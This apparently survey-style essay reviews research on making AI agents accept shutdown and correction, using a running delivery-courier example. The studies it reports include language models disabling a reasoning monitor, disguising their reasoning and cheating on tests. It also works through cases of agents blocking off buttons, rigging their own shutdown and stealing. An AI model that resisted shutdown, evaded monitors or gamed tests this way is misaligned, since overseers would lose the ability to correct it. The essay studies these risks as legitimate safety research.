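Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simple grid world. On the way to its target, the agent crossed a tile that had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. Agents with the transformed goal accepted a request in 89% of runs in one layout and 92% in another, about as often as one was triggered. Ordinary agents, and agents with an extra reward for shutting down, accepted in fewer than 10% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse usually took a detour to disable the tile first, in 63% of runs in one layout and 80% in the other.

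In another test, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit prompted an update to their goal. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation. But agents with this reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for an update, like the courier with a credit of 120.

The same paper tested the idea on three language models by describing the goal in a prompt. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, and they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down before they submitted the code if it detected that they meant to cheat. When the prompt set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed version of the goal, they did so 1% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

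The models kept cheating about 92% of the time, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. Hudson intended this, because the transformation is meant to make an agent with a bad goal correctable, not to improve the goal. The result is weaker evidence for the transformation itself, because simply telling the models that shutdown came first might have worked just as well. None of the prompts did that, and in Schlatter's experiments a similar instruction stopped nearly all resistance. Hudson expects training a language model on the transformed goal to have more robust effects than a prompt, but hasn't tried it.

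### How much of the objective has to be right?

An agent with any of these objectives still does whatever its objective ranks highest. If the courier's programmers gave the bonus for accepting updates the wrong sign, the courier would score 100 for leaving the button alone and refusing, and 99 for leaving it alone and accepting. It would then refuse every order. Hudson's theorem would still be true but wouldn't apply to this courier.

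Carey argues that designers should look for systems that obey shutdown orders as long as one small part works, and that part should be one people can check. A bonus for accepting updates is much easier to check than a complete set of beliefs about what people want. But the bonus makes the courier correctable only if its programmers also correctly specify which channels can carry a genuine order and which actions would create another agent, and ensure that the courier never gains by blocking the button. If they get one of these wrong, the courier may have a reason to resist when they try to fix it.

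## Do unranked options or broader goals make an agent easier to correct?

Every objective the courier has had so far ranks a full day's deliveries against a morning's. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests leaving that comparison out. The agent would have preferences only between histories of the same length, measured by how long it runs before someone shuts it down. The courier would prefer 100 parcels in a full day to 99 in a full day, and 10 in a morning to 9 in a morning. But it would have no preference between a morning and a full day, however many parcels it delivered in each.

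Mornings and full days would then be unranked, like the graduate's two careers. But although £500 a year didn't settle the graduate's choice, a large enough salary presumably would have, whereas no number of parcels would be enough in the courier's case.

Thornley uses "preference" to describe behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. So designers only need to train a pattern of choices. They don't need to get the agent's other goals right, and Thornley's main example is an agent that wants only paperclips. The proposal is a fallback in case designers fail to build an agent that does what people want or reliably dislikes resisting shutdown.

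### Why the courier leaves its button alone

Suppose that blocking the button costs the courier one parcel and cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1.

| | Parcels if shutdown is early | Parcels if it runs all day | Chance of early shutdown | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 55 |
| Block the button | 9 | 99 | 0.1 | 90 |

A courier that maximises expected parcels blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's courier compares blocking the button with leaving it alone separately for each length of run. Leaving it alone delivers 10 parcels instead of 9 if the shutdown is early, and 100 instead of 99 if the courier runs all day. Blocking makes a full day more likely, but the courier doesn't prefer full days, so it has no reason to give up the extra parcel.

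People usually go wrong when they reason like this. Thornley borrows an example from Joyce in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to a smashed windscreen or an intact one, you will wish you had kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, and you would rather lose $10 than a windscreen. The courier doesn't prefer 99 parcels in a full day to 10 in a morning, so the reasoning works for it.

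The proof assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between results when it has no preference between them. Thornley expects this of any competent agent, and illustrates it with an ice cream shop. You are getting a free ice cream, a wheel will decide the flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours on it. The seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, and you would decline.

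Let $X_l$ be what the agent expects from action *X* if its history turns out to have length *l*. Suppose that *X* and *Y* each leave some chance of all the same lengths. Thornley proves that the agent will choose *X* over *Y* if

$$X_l\succeq Y_l \text{ for every } l,\quad\text{and}\quad X_l\succ Y_l \text{ for some } l.$$

Thornley calls this property Neutrality. In other words, the agent never pays to shift probability from one length to another.

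A courier with no preference between mornings and full days would choose at random whether to block its button if blocking guaranteed a full day and leaving the button alone guaranteed an early shutdown. Thornley replies that competent agents don't face choices like that, because they never give a possible length a probability of exactly zero. An agent that did could never revise that zero, whatever evidence it saw later. That is a good reason for agents to avoid zeros, but a real program might still round a tiny probability down to zero, and then the proof wouldn't apply.

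### When resisting costs nothing

The courier leaves its button alone because blocking it would lose a parcel. If it could gain a parcel by using the button's battery elsewhere, it would block the button, as it would under Holtman's and Hudson's designs. Thornley thinks such cases will be rare, since resisting shutdown nearly always takes time or energy that the agent could have used for its goals. In the remaining cases, he expects agents to resist either by accident or openly and with little effort. A paperclip-making agent might accidentally block its off button by building its factory over it if that were the most convenient site, but it would leave the button alone if the button were elsewhere. Owners could install several independent off switches, so that the agent is very unlikely to disable all of them by chance.

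An agent might also resist on purpose if it would take surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so could go on to make many paperclips. But surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence. Thornley therefore expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, and so to be very unlikely to succeed.

Thornley's agents can also benefit from rigging their own shutdown, as the courier did when it set its button to go off if the road was shut. Suppose an agent has earned $2 for its user and is waiting for a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, the agent will keep running but earn nothing more. If it goes well, the user will probably shut the agent down early, but it will earn another $3 if it survives. Averaged over the cases where it runs to the end, the agent expects $2.50. If it first builds a robot that resists shutdown after a good toss,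 more of those cases will follow good tosses, and the average will rise to $3.33. An early shutdown leaves the agent with $2 whether or not it builds the robot, so it builds the robot if building is free.

If the robot costs $1, the agent ends up with less at both lengths and doesn't build it. Thornley adds that if the agent did build the robot, it would do so as cheaply as possible and wouldn't pay extra to hide it, so people would probably notice. These replies make the problem look manageable in practice, but they depend on guesses about what will be cheap.

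### Can such an agent do useful work?

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose the courier could spend the morning fitting a trailer. It would deliver nothing if its owner shut it down at noon, but 130 parcels in a full day, instead of 10 and 100. Neither plan is better at both lengths. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, which ranks actions by

$$V(X)=\sum_l u_l(X_l),$$

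where $u_l$ measures the utility of what the agent gets in a history of length *l*. The probability of each length doesn't appear in the formula. Designers decide how much each length counts, by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable pairs of gambles. If they make a parcel in a full day count 99 times as much as one in a morning, the courier behaves as if there were always a 1% chance of an early shutdown. The trailer then scores 0.99 × 130 = 128.7, and starting deliveries at once scores 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.1, so the courier fits the trailer.

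The courier will also look both ways before crossing a road, because a collision with a lorry would leave it delivering fewer parcels in a history of the same length. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so the collision wouldn't shorten the history in the relevant sense.

The stronger rule fills in nearly all the gaps in the courier's preferences. It ranks any two actions that leave some chance of all the same lengths, and Thornley thinks a competent agent never has to choose between any others. So once the courier is at work, its preferences over the options it actually has are complete, and it will usually have one best action. The gaps did their job in training, when the agent faced outright choices between lengths. They leave behind a ranking that ignores the chance of shutdown. (The courier still doesn't maximise expected utility, because its preferences violate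 the independence axiom.)

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train this pattern. They put simple agents in small grids containing coins. Each run ended after a fixed number of moves, unless the agent stepped on a button that delayed the end. An ordinary reward would teach an agent to press the button whenever the extra time let it reach more coins. Thornley and colleagues had each agent repeat the same grid many times, and gave it less for choosing a length it had already chosen often. In run *i*, the reward for a coin of value *c* is

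$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length.

Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent's first two runs were short. In the third run, the formula multiplies its coins by 0.9 if the run is short and by about 1.11 if it is long. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember its earlier runs, so the best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can in that time. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over two or more runs does both perfectly.

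They measure the two parts separately. If $p_l$ is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*, and *C* is the value of the coins it collects, then

$$\text{neutrality}=-\sum_l p_l\log_2 p_l,\qquad \text{usefulness}=\sum_l p_l\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid l]}{\max\mathbb{E}[C\mid l]}.$$

With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each length half the time and 0 for one that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The simple agents learned to be useful and neutral, and didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to get good at collecting coins.

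Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried the same reward on neural networks and language models. In October 2026 they found that the order of the answer options had partly produced their first language-model results, and they reran those experiments. In the updated version, neural networks trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness in grids they hadn't seen, compared with 0 and about 0.65 for networks trained with an ordinary reward. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from overfitting to the training grids.

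The language models had to choose when someone would shut them down and how good their work would be. In one prompt, a model could produce an analysis scoring 5 or 3 if it stopped after 50,000 steps, and 9 or 7 if it stopped after 100,000. The aim was for it to choose at random between the 5 and the 9 and never take the 3 or the 7. After training, all four models nearly always avoided the worse work. Their neutrality rose from at most 0.06 with ordinary training to between 0.65 and 0.88. (Because of how the researchers estimated it, a perfectly random model would have scored about 0.90.)

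A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to change the odds of shutdown, a kind of choice they hadn't practised. For example, a legal summary would score 3 if shutdown came early, which had a 65% chance, and 9 if it came late. The model could write a script that cut the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but the summary would then score 1 or 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent wouldn't write it. In a follow-up test, the gain in expected score was always small.

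| Model | Neutrality, new reward | Paid, ordinary reward | Paid, new reward | Paid for a small gain, ordinary reward | Paid for a small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved every model in the right direction. Added randomness alone wouldn't explain the change, because the models almost never gave anything up to bring shutdown forward, and two of them declined more often than not when the gain was small.

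But all four still paid in most of the main test. The result for gpt-oss-20b fits the theory especially badly. It chose almost at random when it could choose between lengths directly, yet it paid to get the longer one in three quarters of its answers. Thornley expects competent agents not to pay to shift between options when they have no preference between them. Larger models, or models also trained on the second kind of choice, may behave more consistently, but a designer can't yet assume that an agent with the right gaps in its preferences will leave its off switch alone.

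### What does ignoring the odds cost?

Thorstad objects that an agent can often do more good in longer histories, and that one trained to ignore this will perform badly. The measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this loss. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that always takes the long run collects 100 coins, while a neutral one averages 50.5. Both score 1 for usefulness, and they still would if the long run offered a million. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that its measure isn't what people normally mean by usefulness.

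This example overstates the problem for an agent at work, which isn't supposed to choose at random between a short day and a long one. But such an agent won't give up anything to get more time, even when its owner would want it to. Suppose the owner has set a timer to shut the courier down at noon and has forgotten that today is the busiest day of the year. The courier won't phone to point this out, even though the call would take only as long as delivering one parcel and would probably let it deliver 90 more. It is hard to see how to fix this without also giving the courier a reason to phone when its owner means to shut it down. Thorstad concludes that whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, which he thinks nobody has established.

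Ignoring the odds of survival can also make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it survives the day. It has a 99% chance of surviving if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals, so honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3. A neutral agent steals anyway, because theft pays more both if it survives ($102 rather than $101) and if it doesn't ($2 rather than $1). Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about not stealing. This is a fair answer for theft, but retraining comes too late if the agent has done something nobody can undo.

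A related criticism is that the agent gives far too much weight to tiny chances that it won't be shut down. Suppose the owner tells the courier that it will be shut down at noon, and the courier is 99.9% sure that this is true. Starting deliveries at once is now worth about 10 parcels, and fitting the trailer about 0.1. But the courier's formula ignores this probability, so it spends the morning fitting a trailer that it will almost certainly never use. Different weights would improve this choice but lead to a worse one when shutdown was unlikely. Thornley similarly criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which plan as if they will never be shut down. A neutral agent can at least give short histories some weight, but that weight doesn't change with the evidence about how likely shutdown is.

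### Putting objectives in strict order

Another way to stop parcels from outweighing obedience is to put the agent's objectives in strict order. The agent compares its options by the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie, as a dictionary looks at the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five objectives:

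1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Access: keep the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: say only what is true.
4. Caution: avoid side effects, especially ones that close off later options.
5. Usefulness: do the task.

Nayebi studies a version of the off-switch game in which the agent and the person may each know things that the other doesn't. Nayebi proves that in a single round an agent with these objectives always waits for the person's decision, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. It allows for mistakes in learning the objectives and gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent violates one of the safety conditions.

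The strict order turns out to be a weighted sum. Nayebi gives the agent the total score

$$U=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5,$$

and keeps the weights far enough apart. Waiting scores +1 for deference and the alternatives score −1, a difference of $2\alpha_1$. Truthfulness can make a difference of at most $2\alpha_3$ and caution at most $\alpha_4$. The score for the task always lies between −*B* and *B*, so it can make a difference of at most $2B\alpha_5$. Waiting therefore wins if

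$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5.$$

So Nayebi's agent still maximises one number, like the courier that counted its owner's wishes as worth *w* parcels. The courier could ignore those wishes on a busy enough day, but Nayebi's agent can't, because *B* limits how much any day's work can be worth.

A strict order can also leave just one eligible action. Suppose the courier asks for approval before taking either route, and both routes are equally good for access, truthfulness and caution. Route B delivers more parcels, so it is the only eligible action. The courier still has only one option, as it did when it cared only about parcels.

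Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully corrigible and still make people worse off on average, or make them better off without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the person overseeing the agent switches it off whenever they should expect its action to be worse than stopping, which a distracted person wouldn't always do.

The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a penalty if the agent changes its own values or gets people to change them. The penalty stops the agent from talking its owner into deleting the rule about deference. It could also discourage the agent from reporting a mistake in its values, since the owner might respond by changing them. Nayebi reduces this problem by measuring the penalty against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the owner can still make changes unprompted.

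### Does safety need all three?

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the stronger claim stated in its title. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an agent tries to serve someone whose preferences it has to learn. Each option combines a task with an instruction to shut down or carry on. The person sends the agent the current instruction and examples of their choices.

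Each of the three could plausibly help. An agent can't learn with certainty what a person wants from a few examples, and the examples may leave some tasks unranked. An agent has "non-Archimedean" utilities if it ranks one good strictly above another, so that no amount of the lower good is worth as much as any amount of the higher one. Such utilities violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Suppose the courier's first choice is to obey and deliver 100 parcels, its second is to obey and deliver none, and its last is to disobey and deliver 100. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and last outcomes to be exactly as good as the second. But every such gamble carries some chance of disobeying, so a courier that puts obedience strictly first prefers the second outcome to all of them.

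"Requires" may be too strong. In Nayebi's one-round game, the agent always defers even though it has complete preferences and ordinary finite weights. This is possible because *B* limits the value of the task, so a designer who couldn't set such a limit would have more need of a strict order.

Giving strict priority to hearing orders can stop an agent from doing its job. Suppose the courier's chance of missing an order is one in a million higher on the road than at the depot. If hearing orders comes strictly first, the courier should never leave the depot. If it instead maximises a weighted sum in which a missed order counts as badly as losing 1,000 parcels, the extra risk is equivalent to losing a thousandth of a parcel, so the courier sets off.

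The philosopher Mitchell Barrington made a related proposal in *Absolutist AI* (2023), to train AI systems with absolute constraints that forbid certain acts however much good they would do. An absolute duty and a top-ranked objective can lead to different choices when breaking the duty once would prevent more violations later. Suppose the courier could stop five other couriers from blocking their off buttons, but only by blocking its own. It would do so if its top-ranked objective were to minimise the number of blocked buttons, but not if it had an absolute duty not to block its own. The duty still needs some rule about risk, because almost anything the courier does has a small chance of damaging the button.

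### Corrigibility as a practice

If the courier's only duty is not to block its shutdown button, it has no reason to repair the button when someone else breaks it. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to repair safety measures, or at least report the damage. An agent that maximised its owner's total control would do this, but it would also disobey a shutdown order so that it could chase a thief who was stealing its owner's radio.

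Peli Grietzer's account of practices offers a middle position between these. Grietzer thinks that corrigibility, like kindness, is something an agent can show in each action rather than a quantity for it to maximise. A corrigible agent promotes corrigibility only through actions that are themselves corrigible. It mends the button, tells its owner about weaknesses in the radio and answers questions honestly, but it doesn't disobey today to be more obedient tomorrow.

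Grietzer's decision rule for kindness shows how this could work, if we keep the same scales and the same limit of 3 points for what comes later. Obeying the shutdown order scores 10 now and nothing later. Chasing the thief scores 1 now, and the 5,000 units of later corrigibility it preserves add only 3 points, for a total of 4, so the courier shuts down. On a quiet afternoon, mending the button and delivering parcels might both score 9 now, but only mending the button adds a point for later, so the courier does that.

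Like Nayebi's limit on the value of the task, Grietzer's cap on later corrigibility prevents the agent from making up for disobeying now by doing enough of something else. Grietzer's rule also gives every action a number, so it too can leave a single best action.

A different problem is that "be corrigible" is so broad that somebody has to decide what it means. The mother who wanted to be a good parent decided that this included letting her daughter take some risks. The courier might decide that being corrigible means respecting its owner's considered judgement, and that an order given in a temper doesn't express that judgement. It would then ignore the order and believe it was being corrigible. A narrow rule, such as "stop within ten seconds of the signal", leaves much less room for interpretation. Designers could have the agent ask its owner what corrigibility requires, but this would work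 only if the agent accepted answers it thought were mistaken.

### Do broad goals tolerate change?

An agent with a broad goal is not necessarily easier to correct just because it is already used to revising its idea of success. The mother may change her mind about camping trips every summer as she revises her idea of what good parenting involves, but she might strongly resist someone who tried to make her stop caring about being a good parent.

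Lukas Gloor's definition of a life goal includes trying to prevent changes to that goal. An agent that held "help people flourish" as a life goal would therefore have a reason to stop its programmers from replacing it, however broad the goal was. An agent that held the same goal as what Gloor calls a life plan would pursue it without trying to prevent changes to it. How easily an agent can be corrected therefore depends on how it holds its goal, which the goal's breadth doesn't determine.

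Designers might want an agent to hold corrigibility as a life goal, so that it protects its willingness to accept correction. Nayebi's penalty for changing values works a little like this. But the agent might also protect any mistake in its understanding of corrigibility.

Stuart Armstrong has pointed out one way in which caring about more things does help. An agent that is about to get a new goal must already care about that goal, or it may ruin the means of achieving it. Suppose the courier's owner plans to have it carry vaccines from next Monday. On Friday the courier can deliver one more parcel by throwing out the van's refrigerator. If it cares only about parcels, it will do so, and the vaccines may spoil even if the courier accepts the new goal on Monday.

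Nobody can list in advance all the ways the owner might change the courier's goal. A courier that gave some weight to many things besides parcels would be less likely to destroy something its next goal needed. But if it cared more about vaccines than about parcels, it might try to get its goal changed early, and if it cared less, it might try to prevent the change. Armstrong's point therefore explains why a correctable agent needs wide concerns, but the agent also has to be neutral about which goal it is given.

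### Which feature does the work?

Whether unranked options make an agent correctable depends on which options are unranked. Suppose the courier delivers letters as well as parcels, and its preferences are incomplete because they don't settle how many letters are worth a parcel. It still prefers more of both, and it will deliver more of both in a full day than in a morning, so it has a reason to block its shutdown button. Thornley's courier leaves its button alone because it has no preference between shorter and longer histories.

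Even that gap isn't strictly necessary, because a designer who could write Thornley's final formula directly into the courier would get the same behaviour from an agent that ranked all the options it faced from the start. Nayebi's agent also has complete preferences. Thornley's agent defers because its ranking gives no weight to the chance of shutdown, and Nayebi's defers because it values waiting for approval more than any day's work.

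How easily an agent can be corrected therefore seems to depend mostly on the content of its preferences, and a broad goal helps only if it includes accepting correction. But designers usually can't write a ranking directly into a modern AI system and have to train it instead. This may be the best argument for unranked options, because it is easy to check how long an agent chose to run and much harder to check whether it has understood everything that counts as interfering with its off switch.
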